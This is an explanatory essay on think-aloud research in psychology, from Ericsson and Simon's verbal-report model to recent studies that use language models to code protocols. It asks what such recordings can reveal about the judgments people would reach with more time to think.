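# What think-aloud research implies for inferring how people would reason with more time

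## What is a think-aloud protocol, and what can it show?

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says when a researcher asks them to voice their thoughts while doing a task, without explaining those thoughts. The task might be a sum, a chess position, a medical case or a questionnaire. Psychologists use these records to study how people get from a problem to an answer, and designers use them to find out where a website confuses people. Thinking aloud is one form of process tracing, which is any method of recording the steps towards an answer, whether through speech, gaze, clicks or timing.

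A think-aloud recording ends with the session, but the person may go on thinking. Suppose someone spends three minutes thinking aloud about whether a politician's claim is true. The recording contains their first steps and perhaps a provisional answer. To infer what they would believe after three hours of reading, checking and talking it over, a listener would have to extrapolate to longer thinking, that is, predict the judgment the person would reach with more time than the recording covers.

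Interest in that prediction comes partly from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act in line with what people want. One approach is to have a system choose, at every step, what a human would choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, argued that this is promising only if the system imitates people's slow judgments. A person's fast and slow judgments are their answers to the same question after little time and after more time. Evans's group used "fast" to mean about thirty seconds or less, while "slow" could include research, experiments and discussion with other people. In a talk on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans described an agent that takes whichever action would earn the highest approval after slow judgment. The hope is that a machine making thousands of such judgments a second could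 do more than any person can, while people could still follow its decisions.

Slow judgments take too long to collect in the numbers a learning system needs. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that ran the work with Evans, says that one example can take up to five hours of deliberation and research. The team therefore collected many quick answers and a few slow ones, and used the quick ones to help predict the slow ones. Evans and colleagues compared human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give some answer whenever it stops and a better one if it runs longer. They granted that the comparison fails for a long calculation, where a person may have no idea of the result until the end. A quick answer can also be wrong without showing any sign of it. A viewer's first impression of a video lecture will agree with a careful verdict if the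 sound is inaudible, but may not if the lecture is full of errors that only source-checking would expose.

Those quick answers were only probabilities. A spoken record also includes which considerations came up, in what order, and which ones the speaker left unchecked. This might help to distinguish the lecture with bad sound from the lecture with bad facts, provided that what people say while thinking has a known relation to their thinking.

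### From introspection to verbal data

Early experimental psychologists studied thought by introspection, which they treated as observing events in consciousness, much as a naturalist observes animals. Edward Titchener claimed that these events were the true subject matter of psychology. Only trained observers were used, because an untrained person was thought likely to miss or misdescribe the events. Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), in *The Think Aloud Method*, a handbook for researchers, attributed the method's decline to the fact that, even with trained observers, only the person doing the thinking could inspect the data. Nobody else could repeat the observation, so disputes about how thought proceeds could not be settled.

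Behaviourists concluded that psychology should stop theorising about processes that no outsider can see, but their experiments still relied on what subjects said. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) pointed out this inconsistency. In an experiment on learning concepts, a subject's "yes" to a card counted as hard data, while the same subject's remark that the rule might be "small yellow circle" counted as introspection. It is hard to find a principle that justifies treating the two differently.

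A few researchers had kept collecting people's spoken thoughts in the meantime. Karl Duncker used them to explain the order in which people try out solutions to a problem, and Adriaan de Groot used them to describe how expert chess players refine a plan while choosing a move. According to van Someren's handbook, this work improved on introspection because its data were the spoken words, which anyone could read and reinterpret, rather than events in consciousness, which were Titchener's data. In work they published in 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built computer models of people solving problems and compared the models' steps with those in the protocols.

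Some psychologists still distrust verbal reports. *Introspection in Problem Solving* (Jäkel and Schreiber, 2013) describes a computer scientist who planned to interview participants about their strategies for a new set of problems. An experimental psychologist advised the computer scientist to collect performance measures and avoid verbal reports.

### What happens in a session

The procedure needs little equipment, but small mistakes can make the data nearly worthless. The researcher seats the person somewhere quiet, starts a recorder and reads out an instruction. *think aloud design kit*, a script for testing websites, contains a typical one. People should say everything they are thinking from the moment they first see the task until they finish it, without planning or explaining what they say, and should "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself loudly". Van Someren and colleagues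 warn against the more natural phrase "tell me what you think", because people hear it as a request for their opinion and then hold back stray ideas that do not seem like proper reasoning.

Next, the person practises thinking aloud on warm-up problems. In one of the handbook's problems, a bottle of wine costs £5 and the wine costs £4.50 more than the bottle, and the person has to work out how much the bottle costs. (Many people first think of 50p, but the answer is 25p.) If the person begins to analyse their own problem-solving, the researcher corrects them and explains the instruction again. Most people need between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour before they talk fairly automatically, and the handbook advises giving up on those who still find it hard by then.

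During the task, the researcher says only "Keep on talking", and only when the person falls silent, however badly the work is going. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, a study of how people interpret questionnaires about their habits, the researcher sat out of view and spoke only after ten seconds of silence. The aim is to remove the listener as far as possible, because people, especially students, have a strong habit of explaining themselves to whoever is present (Ericsson and Simon, 1998, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*).

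Speech produced in this way is fragmentary. For the multiplication 24 × 36, Ericsson and Simon gave "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty" as typical utterances. These fit two calculations equally well. The person may have multiplied 24 by 6 and then by 30. Six times four is 24, so they write 4 and carry 2; six times two is 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and the total is 864. Or they may have multiplied 36 by 4 and then by 20, which also involves carrying a 2, reaching fourteen, and arriving at 144 and 720. The utterances show that the person used long multiplication and how far they had got, but not which number they multiplied by which. To settle that, an analyst would need a further utterance or another kind of trace, such as the person's gaze.

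### Speaking during the task and speaking afterwards

The session just described produces concurrent reports, in which people speak about something while they are attending to it. In a retrospective report, people describe their thinking after the task is over. Van de Wiel's (2017) guide to studying how experts work, *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols*, classes thinking aloud and recorded group discussions as concurrent. It classes free recall, explanations and accounts given after the task as retrospective.

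People who report their thinking only at the end don't have to talk and work at once, but they have to rely on memory. According to Van Someren and colleagues, knowing how the problem came out typically helps people recall the steps that led there, while they forget the odd and fruitless ones, so their account is more orderly than their thinking was. Sometimes people tidy up on purpose to avoid looking foolish, but often they do it without noticing. This is a serious loss for anyone hoping to predict longer thinking, because someone who dropped an idea in the second minute might well return to it in the second hour.

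The reliability of a retrospective report depends on the delay and on the question. Right after a short task, people can still recall part of what they attended to. After a long series of similar trials, they may confuse one trial with another or have only a general impression left. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking about particular events, and cited wartime interviews with combat pilots as a model. The interviewers first asked each pilot to think of one occasion of acute disorientation in the air, and then to say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. "How did you do these tasks?" is a worse question because it prompts people to theorize about themselves, and a listener cannot easily separate the theory from the memories.

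### Ericsson and Simon's model

Ericsson and Simon argued that psychologists who record speech need a theory of how people produce it, just as physicists who weigh things rely on at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. Their theory uses only assumptions that most psychologists of memory already shared. A person has a large long-term memory, which is slow to search, and a small short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. The information a person is attending to, called heeded information, is in short-term memory at that moment, and a concurrent report can draw only on this information. Some of it is also stored in long-term memory, and the person may or may not be able to retrieve it later for a retrospective report.

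Much thinking therefore can't be reported. When an adult adds 3 and 4, only the two numbers, the idea of adding and the answer 7 enter short-term memory and can be reported, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Multiplying 17 by 45 gives the person more to report: the 7 and the 45, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the answer 765. Ericsson and Simon expected reports to capture steps no shorter than a second or two. Recognising a familiar face or word takes a fraction of that time, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Practice can make a process that once took effort about ten times faster, and its intermediate results then stop passing through short-term memory. A novice may therefore have more to report than an expert about the same move. However, in their later article Ericsson and Simon cited evidence that experts working on representative problems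 from their field still voice planning, evaluation and reasoning.

Between heeding something and saying it, a speaker may have more or less to do, and the model distinguishes three levels of verbalisation accordingly.

At Level 1, the information a person is attending to is already in verbal form, and they just say it aloud. For example, someone multiplying in their head might silently repeat an intermediate result, such as "one forty four", to remember it. To think aloud, they only have to repeat it out loud.

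At Level 2, the information is in a nonverbal form, such as a picture, and the person has to put it into words. For example, people asked to count the windows of their own house tend to imagine walking through the rooms and then name what they see. *Attitudes Towards Sport in Early Adolescence*, which adapted a questionnaire for younger pupils, used this task as its warm-up exercise.

At Level 3 the speaker must select or infer before speaking. Drivers who have to report every hazard they perceive are selecting, since they must keep checking whether what they notice is a hazard. Speakers infer when researchers ask them for reasons. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A player who must give a reason for each move has to come up with one even for moves made without a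 reason.

### What the model predicts

Ericsson and Simon predicted that Level 1 reports would not affect people's thinking, not even its speed. They predicted that Level 2 reports would slow people down and have gaps when the task demanded full attention, but that people would otherwise go through much the same steps. At Level 3 the steps themselves may change, because the request makes people attend to things they would have passed over. The change should be large only where the requested information would not have come up in silence. Many experiments have since tested these predictions, and psychologists still dispute the results.

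A further prediction is that people asked why they acted as they did, or how they generally approach such problems, will have to work out an answer if they never held one in short-term memory, as may be the case. The same applies when they are asked why they behaved differently from another group in the experiment, since their thinking included no such comparison. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had concluded in 1977, from a large set of experiments, that people often cannot report accurately what influenced them. Ericsson and Simon used this argument to reply that many of those experiments had asked for information the subjects never had. Austin and Delaney (1998), in *Protocol Analysis as a Tool for Behavior Analysis*, also caution researchers against asking people to reflect on the causes of their own behaviour.

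One kind of unanswerable question is what Ericsson and Simon called probing for hypothetical states, which means asking people how they would have responded if conditions had been different. "What would you conclude if you had three hours?" is a question of this type. People can't answer it from memory of their thinking, because the thinking did not happen. They have to forecast their own conclusions, with roughly the means that a close friend would use. The forecast may be good and worth collecting, but it doesn't inherit any trust that a think-aloud record earns by staying close to what the person attended to. Extrapolating from the record requires a model of how this person thinks, built from what they did attend to in the time they had.

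The model can be hard to test because whether a request counts as Level 2 or Level 3 depends on what the person would have attended to in silence, which nobody observes directly. If talking changes performance on some task, a defender can always reply that the request must have been Level 3. Ericsson and Simon treated this as an advantage and proposed using the size of the change as a clue to how people do the task. They also admitted that it is "something of a bootstrap operation" to test a theory with data that the same theory is needed to interpret. The procedure seems acceptable if an analysis of the task fixes the level before the experiment begins, but if researchers assign the level afterwards, almost any result would fit the model.

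### Reports as data

Ericsson and Simon treated a verbal description as behaviour that a theory of the person's thinking has to account for, just as it would a reaction time or an eye movement. They explicitly declined to assume that the description is accurate, or that it has any special standing as a direct observation of thought. Think-aloud protocols can therefore be used as evidence without assuming that people can observe their own minds.

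Their own example shows the difference. Suppose a researcher suspects that someone solved a problem by way of an intermediate goal, X. If the researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a yes is weak evidence, because the person could say it for many reasons, including politeness, without consulting any memory of the solution. If the researcher asks whether there were any subgoals and the person names X, the evidence is better, although the question still hints at the kind of answer the researcher wants. The evidence is strongest when the person, unprompted, mentions trying to reach X while working on the problem, and their moves at that point do lead towards X. Each case is stronger than the last because the person's words are harder to explain in any other way.

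The same reasoning applies to the politician's claim. If someone thinking aloud about it says they have an open mind, a listener learns very little, because people say that whether or not it is true. The listener learns more if the person mutters that the jobs figure probably leaves out part-time work and starts looking for the table it came from. This reveals a specific doubt and a way to settle it, and a listener who had the table could make a reasonable guess at where the next ten minutes would lead.

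### How a report can go wrong

Reports can mislead in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because each spoils a prediction differently.

Reactivity is a change in a person's thinking, or in its result, caused by asking them to report it. To detect it, researchers compare people who talk with a silent control, a matched group or condition that does the same task without speaking. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) found that students who thought aloud while reading line graphs interpreted fewer of them correctly than students who first studied the graphs in silence. But Ericsson and Simon noted that performance mostly improves when people have to describe and explain their thinking. Even then, the record is a poor guide to what the same person would have thought if left alone. Someone designing an AI system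 can choose whether it should imitate the thinking people do when asked to explain it or the thinking they do when left alone.

A report is incomplete when it leaves out steps that took place. Henry Ruger found in 1910 that people could solve the same mechanical puzzle several times and still give only a sketchy account of how they did it. Duncker's rule was that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains and unreliable for what it omits. So a listener may give weight to a consideration the speaker mentions, but should not infer that an unmentioned one played no part, or that it would play none later.

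Confabulation is a sincere report of a reason or step that did not play the role the person claims. It lowers the report's veridicality, which is how closely the report matches the thinking it describes. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, children played on a wheel of fortune that displayed different patterns before a win and before a loss. One boy had learned to predict the outcomes correctly, but when asked how the patterns differed, he said he did not know. When the experimenters pressed him, he described a difference that did not match the patterns. Ericsson and Simon attribute the error to a gap in his memory, which the pressure led him to fill. The experimenters could tell that his answer was wrong because they knew the patterns, but such a check is seldom available when someone explains their view of a political claim.

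## How is a recording turned into a model of someone's reasoning?

In work on puzzles that began in the late 1950s, Newell and Simon developed the classic way of building a model of someone's thinking from a recording. The researcher transcribes the speech, cuts the transcript into short segments, codes each segment as a step in the task, and joins the steps into a path. Finally, the researcher writes a computer program and checks whether it takes the same path.

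### Subject 3 and the missing digits

In their best-known puzzle, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver has to find the digits that make this sum correct:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ------
  ROBERT
```

*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) includes the first 25 phrases of one protocol, from Subject 3, a solver who starts with one hint, that D is 5. Each phrase covers a single thing, so "Now I have 2 A's" and "and 2 L's" count as two phrases.

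Near the start, Subject 3 says "each D is 5" and then "therefore, T is zero". An analyst codes this as one operation, processing column 1 (counting from the right), with "D is 5" as the input and two outputs, "T is 0" and a 1 carried into column 2. Subject 3 first mentions the carry fourteen phrases later, while looking at the two Ls that add up to R, saying "Of course I'm carrying a 1", and concludes that R must be odd. The analyst codes this as processing column 2, with the carry as input and "R is odd" as output. Subject 3 then goes over the reason again: two equal numbers add up to an even number, and the extra 1 makes it odd. The analyst codes this as a second pass through column 2, so the path backs up and repeats a step.

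The result is a search graph, which Newell and Simon called a problem behavior graph. Each node is a state of knowledge, meaning everything the solver knows about the puzzle at that moment, and each link is an operation that adds to it. The graph leaves out some of what Subject 3 said, such as remarks about writing down a result or looking for a letter to work on.

The program meant to reproduce the path consists of rules, each with a condition and an action. One rule is roughly "if you know which digit a letter stands for, find a column containing that letter and process it". Starting from D = 5, this rule leads to column 1, which gives T = 0 and the carry. A second rule checks that 0 isn't already assigned to another letter. The first rule then applies to T, but no other column contains a T. At the same point, Subject 3 asks whether there are any other Ts and answers "No". A third rule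 picks a new letter, R, and a fourth goes to column 2 and works out that R is odd. The program matches the subject's reasoning up to here, but reproducing the second pass through column 2 would take more rules.

### How good does the match have to be?

Newell and Simon required an explanation of problem solving to be able to solve the problem. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012), a retrospective by a psychologist who trained in the method, lists two of the ways researchers then judged the fit: the proportion of the person's steps that the rules covered, and the number of rules relative to the number of states.

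The share of a recording that a program reproduces means little without a count of the program's rules. As Waterman and Newell pointed out, one can always write a separate rule for every node in the graph. Each rule's condition is everything the person knew at that moment, and its action is whatever they did next. Such a program would reproduce the entire recording, but it couldn't predict what the person would do even one second after the recording ended, because they would then be in a state that no rule mentions. A program with a dozen rules that covers most of the path is a far better basis for extrapolation than one with two hundred rules that covers all of it.

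Simon and Newell gave only a loose estimate of how much behaviour their own programs reproduced. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article based on the last chapter of their then-forthcoming book, they wrote that a few general properties of human search accounted for "most" of the behaviour observed in cryptarithmetic (puzzles of the DONALD + GERALD kind), chess and logic proofs. That claim is about the kinds of steps people take, so we can't infer from it how well a program fitted to one person's first ten minutes would predict the next ten.

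Simon and Newell concluded that a protocol reflects the structure of the task as well as the solver's way of representing and searching it. There are 362,880 ways to assign the puzzle's nine remaining digits, and they estimated from think-aloud data that a person gets through only about ten states of knowledge a minute. Yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, and they find the letters in roughly the same order, starting with T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, and then the rest. Anyone who looks for the column with the fewest possibilities left will follow this order because of the arithmetic. In the fifth column, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is 0, E is 9. In the sixth, 5 plus G gives R, so R is more than 5. Since R is also odd and 9 is taken, R must be 7.

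So one could predict much of what a solver halfway through this puzzle will do next while knowing almost nothing about them. Someone wondering whether a politician's jobs figure is right has no column to turn to as the solver does, so I would be surprised if a method that worked on the puzzle worked nearly as well on the jobs figure.

Researchers had largely given up the method by the 1990s. Ohlsson thinks this was partly because there was no systematic way to combine results from many people, each with their own graph and rules, and partly because researchers did not find the general strategies that Newell and Simon had hoped for. The method was also very slow.

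### The first automatic coder

In 1971, Waterman and Newell tried to speed up the analysis with a program, PAS-I, which they also hoped would be more objective than a human analyst because its rules were fixed. It handled only cryptarithmetic. It started from segments that a person had already cut, looked for key words such as letters, digits and "equals", and turned them into statements like "R is odd". It then grouped the statements around operations and assembled the graph.

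Between those last two stages, it added steps that nobody had spoken, which is more questionable. It assumed that everything a solver knows came from an earlier operation. In one example, to explain the statement that R is 7, the system infers that the solver processed column 1 and got the carry, supposed that L was 3, and then processed column 2 to get 7. A human analyst has to do much the same, since people leave steps out. But if the solver had guessed that R was 7, the graph would contain a calculation that never took place. A program that reproduced this calculation would get credit for matching the coder's theory rather than the solver's reasoning.

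Theory can affect the analysis even earlier, when someone transcribes the recording. When a person solves this puzzle aloud, "are" sounds like "R", and "suppose I make this a 6" sounds like "suppose I make this A 6". The typist has to decide which was meant from the intonation and from what would make sense.

PAS-I performed worst on remarks about the puzzle as a whole. It could not represent Subject 3's observation that everything had to be consistent with having ten letters for ten numbers, or the question "I'm only two numbers short, aren't I?" It also stopped at the graph, without producing the rules. Waterman and Newell listed predicting behaviour among the jobs such programs might one day do, but thought it more remote than describing behaviour or inducing the rules.

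### A short transcript coded by hand

The Game of 24 is a simpler puzzle in which a player combines four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to make 24. A state is the set of numbers still available. The example below is made up and starts with 3, 4, 9 and 13.

| Words (constructed) | Coded as | Numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| "Thirteen and nine, twenty-two" | 13 + 9 | 3, 4, 22 |
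| "plus four, twenty-six" | 22 + 4 | 3, 26 |
| "take away three, twenty-three, no" | 26 − 3 | 23 |
| "There must be some multiplication here" | nothing | |
| "Three eights would do it" | subgoal, linked backwards from 24 | 3, 8 |
| "Thirteen minus nine is four" | return to the start, then 13 − 9 | 3, 4, 4 |
| "and the other four, eight" | 4 + 4 | 3, 8 |
| "times three" | 8 × 3 | 24 |

Drawn as a diagram, this has seven states and seven links. One branch runs from the starting numbers to a dead end at 23. Another runs from the starting numbers to 24 in three operations. A link also runs backwards from 24 to the pair 3 and 8, because the player worked out that they needed those numbers before they knew how to get them.

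A coder who follows the rules leaves the fourth remark out of the graph because it names no numbers and leads to no new state. But that remark is where the player switches from adding numbers to looking for factors. The graph shows only that the player changed direction. Someone trying to guess what this player would do with another three minutes, or on the next problem, might learn more from that remark than from the three sums before it.

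The next line, "Three eights would do it," also takes judgment to code. One coder might read it as a subgoal, while another might read it as a fact about multiplication and draw no link. To measure such disagreements, researchers can count the states and links they would have to add, remove or change to turn one coder's graph into the other's, then divide by the larger number of states plus the larger number of links. Here the graphs differ by one link out of fourteen items, or about 0.07, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though the coders disagree about whether the player had a plan.

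### Nearly five thousand transcripts

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this coding to the Game of 24 on a scale Newell and Simon could not have managed. They recruited 700 people online and assigned 640 to think aloud and 60 to a silent control group. Each person did two practice problems and then ten more, with up to three minutes for each, and entered equations by pressing on-screen buttons. The team drew 200 problems from a website that records how often players solve each one, and gave every participant a range from easy to hard.

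Participants worked without a researcher present, but a voice detector checked every 20 seconds whether they were talking enough and prompted them to say more if not. After each problem, they rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who gave a rating of 3 or less out of 5 got a reminder. Of 6,400 trials, the team discarded 1,240 because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the task. They dropped another 174 from people who had lost at least half their trials in this way, 17 with corrupted audio, and 22 from a problem that repeated one of the practice ones. This left 4,947 trials from 541 people. The results therefore describe people who are willing to talk through arithmetic to a computer, and the one in five trials without relevant speech may have involved a different kind of thinking.

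OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper, transcribed the recordings. The researchers gave a language model ten transcripts they had coded themselves, and the model then wrote a short program for each transcript that built the search graph. Another program checked each graph for mistakes, such as a wrong sum or the use of a number that was no longer available, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

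To check the graphs' accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, and the team compared seven language models with them using the measure described above. All seven models' graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the humans' graphs matched each other, though the results for the best three overlapped considerably with the human range. Wurgaft and colleagues used the graphs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which made the fewest errors. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code their 50 trials, and at that rate the full set would have taken 816 hours. The model coded the full set in under 2 hours for $74.

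The coder, whether human or machine, saw the participant's submitted answer as well as the transcript. Knowing the answer helps the coder interpret half-finished phrases, which is sensible if the aim is to describe how people reached their answers. But the coder could have taken the last part of a successful path from the answer rather than from anything the person said. A test of whether early speech predicts a later answer would therefore need coders who did not know the answer.

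### What the graphs showed

People added most often, multiplied and subtracted somewhat less, and divided far less. Certain sequences of two or three operations also turned up much more often than they did for a simulated player making the same number of random moves. This is encouraging for prediction, at least on this task, because the next move depends on patterns that a model could learn from other people.

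Few players worked backwards from the goal. Only 445 trials, or 9%, contained a subgoal, and 58% of the participants never set one. Most subgoals were pairs of factors, such as 3 and 8. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest this is because only four pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24, while there are many more ways to reach it by adding. Players solved 65% of the trials with one subgoal and 53% of those with none. They solved 47% of those with two or more, perhaps because people set a second subgoal when the first has failed. I would not rely on these differences, because they shrank or lost significance when the team used graphs from the two next-best language models. Those models made more errors, but a finding about human planning should not depend much on which model did the coding.

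Players succeeded 20% of the time on the 29 problems that require division, and 59% of the time on the others. Of the people who failed the division problems, 47% never tried dividing. The researchers took this as a sign that people often fail because an option does not occur to them. Some may have considered division without saying so, since a graph contains only what people said and the coder picked up. But if the researchers' interpretation is right, it is hard to extrapolate to longer thinking. A model fitted to three minutes of reasoning without division would probably continue without it, whereas the person might think of division in the fifth minute, and we could not predict from the record when that would happen.

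### The silent controls

The 60 people in the control condition did the same problems as three of the think-aloud groups. They solved 53% of trials, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on those problems (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud also made people slower. They averaged 125.1 seconds per trial, compared with 117.7 in the control condition, and this difference was clearer (p = 0.008).

Talking may still reduce accuracy, despite the first result. If the test was two-sided, a rough calculation from the p-value gives a plausible range from no loss to a loss of about eight percentage points. A very large loss, such as fifteen points, is unlikely, but the comparison cannot distinguish a loss of five points from none. The groups may also not be perfectly matched, because the team removed trials without relevant speech from the think-aloud condition and could not apply the same filter to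 people who were silent by design.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether talking changed which problems people found hard, as one would expect if it led them to reason differently. Success rates on each problem correlated at 0.83 between two random halves of the think-aloud group and at 0.79 between that group and the silent controls, which is not a significant difference. This is good evidence that talking didn't completely change how people reasoned. It is weaker evidence about the paths they took, because two people can fail the same problem in different ways, and the silent group left no spoken record from which to draw a graph. Judging how far this result generalises requires the wider research on reactivity, which includes many more tasks.

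### Coding talk that is less like arithmetic

Sums are about the easiest thing to code, since "thirteen minus nine is four" is hard to interpret any other way. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning Think-Aloud Protocol*, Ren, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used language models to code the remarks of 98 students who thought aloud while studying for 90 minutes. Self-regulated learning is how students plan, check and adjust their own studying. Half of the students worked on the geometry of ellipses and half on population genetics. The team picked six codes, including setting a subgoal, ruling out an answer and noticing that one does not understand. Three language models decided whether each code applied to a given remark.

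The models agreed with the human coders 78% of the time in mathematics and 56% in biology. Half of the remarks in the test were true examples of the code and half were not, so the models did barely better in biology than the 50% expected from guessing. Giving them more information about the task or the course made no difference.

The gap was widest for remarks in which students noticed they didn't understand something. With one version of the instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 24 of the 25 such remarks in mathematics but only 5 of the 25 in biology. The mathematics students tended to say things like "I'm confused". Biology students were more likely to mix the doubt with the subject matter, such as by saying they were guessing from an example on the page that P was the dominant allele. People who talk through a political claim probably sound more like the biology students, so a model could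 miss their doubts, which are among the best clues that their views might shift if they had longer to think.

On average, Claude recognised about 58% of the true examples and wrongly accepted about 16% of the false ones. Its performance could be worse on a whole transcript, because any one code applies to only a small part of what people say. If a code applied to one remark in twenty, then at these rates about five out of every six remarks Claude picked out would be wrong.

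Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so a current model might well code more accurately. But no model can be shown to be much more accurate than the people whose codes it is marked against, and those codes are themselves uncertain. Ren and colleagues reported that their human coders reached a kappa of 0.65 in mathematics and 0.66 in biology, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders agreed about equally well in both subjects, so the biology remarks were not simply harder for everyone.

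### Who chooses the states?

Better coders would still face a deeper difficulty, because every search graph depends on a list of the states a person could be in and the steps they could take between them. In the Game of 24, the rules supply most of this list. Simon and Newell accepted that their theory explained behaviour only after someone had worked out how the solver represented the problem, and that they could do little more than guess where that representation came from.

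A tennis tournament example shows how much the choice of problem space can matter. A club is holding a knockout tournament with 109 players and wants to pair them so as to play as few matches as possible. Someone could search through the possible draws, but there are far too many. They could instead notice that each match eliminates one player and 108 players have to go, so every draw takes 108 matches. A think-aloud protocol from someone in the middle of the first approach could be turned into a good graph of the draws they considered and rejected. The graph could support a prediction that they would consider more draws, but it would not show that they were about to stop, because the state they reach next is outside the space it describes.

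People who think for three hours instead of three minutes have more chances to change their representation in this way. With the politician's claim, the analyst doesn't even have an agreed starting list. One coder might treat each piece of evidence about the jobs figure as a state, while another might code how far the person trusts the politician. The same words would then produce two different graphs, which could lead to different predictions about where the person would end up. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest letting language models write more open-ended programs from what people say, so that the researcher doesn't have to fix the possible steps in advance. Such programs might be able to represent a remark like "there has to be some multiplication here". But the account of what the person was thinking would depend more on the language model and be harder to check by hand.

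## Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

A search graph shows how someone reasoned while talking. If we use it to predict what they would conclude with more time, we assume they would have reasoned in much the same way in silence. Results from the Game of 24 give this assumption some support, since the people who thought aloud and the silent controls found the same problems hard. But that is a single arithmetic game, and talking seems to make a large difference on some other tasks.

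By the late 1980s, most researchers accepted Ericsson and Simon's view that plain thinking aloud slows people down a little and changes nothing else. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, argued that the evidence for this was thin. Of the 14 earlier studies they counted as fair tests, seven had set out to look for effects of thinking aloud. In three of these, people took longer when they thought aloud, and in a fourth they solved fewer problems in a fixed period. The other seven found no effect, but they were smaller, and some measured only accuracy or only speed.

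### Four tasks, aloud and in silence

Russo and colleagues paid 24 students to attend five two-hour sessions. In the first session, the students practised all the reporting methods on a number puzzle. In each of the other four, they did a different task under a different condition: in silence, thinking aloud, or with one of two kinds of retrospective report. Each session had ten practice problems and 45 that counted.

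One task was to add three three-digit numbers mentally, working from the right-hand column and never going back. Another was to unscramble five-letter anagrams such as GORRI. In the third, students chose which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff. Comparing a 0.32 chance of $6.90 with a 0.54 chance of $4.30, for example, takes two multiplications (about $2.21 against $2.32). The last was Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the pattern in a grid of figures and choose the missing one.

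| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time per correct answer, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 s and 41.2 s (22% longer) |
| Mental addition | 14 points lower | 14.8 s and 15.9 s (7% longer) |
| Anagrams | no significant change | 14.2 s and 20.4 s (44% longer) |
| Raven's matrices | no significant change | 35.8 s and 38.4 s (7% longer) |

Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud changed accuracy most on gambles, and that Raven's matrices was the only task with no significant change in either accuracy or time. They had expected any effects to appear on addition, which fills short-term memory with partial results, and on Raven's, where figures have to be put into words. Anagrams and gambles use letters and numbers, which people can simply say. They concluded that nobody could yet predict from theory which tasks thinking aloud would leave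 unchanged.

Of these results, only the one on gambles conflicts with Ericsson and Simon's predictions. Talking should not have affected the students' accuracy, but it raised their accuracy by 20 points. Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could disrupt tasks with a heavy memory load, which covers the addition result. They had also predicted that putting images into words would only slow people down, which fits the steady accuracy on Raven's.

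That figure is uncertain. Each student did each task under only one condition, so every comparison is between six people and six others. The analysis allowed for how well each student did overall, but not for whether a student was especially good at multiplication. In the practice session, everyone had used a method that required them to explain why they looked where they did, and Russo and colleagues acknowledged that this could have affected the later sessions.

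They offered four possible causes of reactivity, and stressed that they were speculating:

- Talking takes mental effort that the task may need. This would explain the errors in addition.
- Hearing a partial result spoken can make it easier to remember, which may have helped with the gambles.
- Having to report gives people a chance to reflect on their method and improve it over many trials.
- People who know that someone will hear their mistakes may try harder. Multiplying out gambles is tedious and it is tempting to estimate, so this too could explain the gain, especially since the talkers also took longer.

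If the last explanation is right, it is unclear which group behaved more normally. Russo and colleagues suggested that the talkers' motivation may be closer to that of at least some people solving problems outside the laboratory. Someone choosing between two pensions probably takes more care than a student silently judging their fortieth pair of gambles.

### Does it help to ask afterwards?

Reports collected after a task are less complete, even if they avoid this problem. In the same experiment, some students reported their thoughts right after each problem, with only their answer in front of them. They made 25% fewer statements than students who thought aloud for addition, and 74% fewer for Raven's matrices. Their reports left out 82% of the first inferences, compared with 30% of the final ones.

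Other students saw the original problem again while they reported. On addition problems, they made about a third more statements than students who had thought aloud (13.3 per problem against 10.1). Russo and colleagues' text describes this difference as a fall, but their table shows a rise. The number probably rose because someone looking at a sum can do it again and report the new working. Some of the extra statements may describe real steps that students thinking aloud had no time to mention, so the count alone does not prove that people made anything up.

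Requiring retrospective reports also affected performance. Students who gave these reports solved the problems in silence, but their accuracy mostly changed in the same direction as that of students who thought aloud. They knew they would have to report, and may have worked more carefully or memorised a few steps to have something to say.

Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, pooled 42 comparisons of the two methods from 29 studies of people trying out websites and other products. People who talked during the tasks took longer on them than people who talked afterwards, but their sessions were shorter overall. People who talked afterwards offered more explanations, descriptions of problems and design suggestions, and they probably found the evaluator's presence more disturbing.

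Hertzum reasons that talking after a task cannot alter what people do during it. Russo and colleagues' results suggest that it can, if people know beforehand that they will be asked to talk. A researcher could wait until the task is over to tell them, but that works only once per person.

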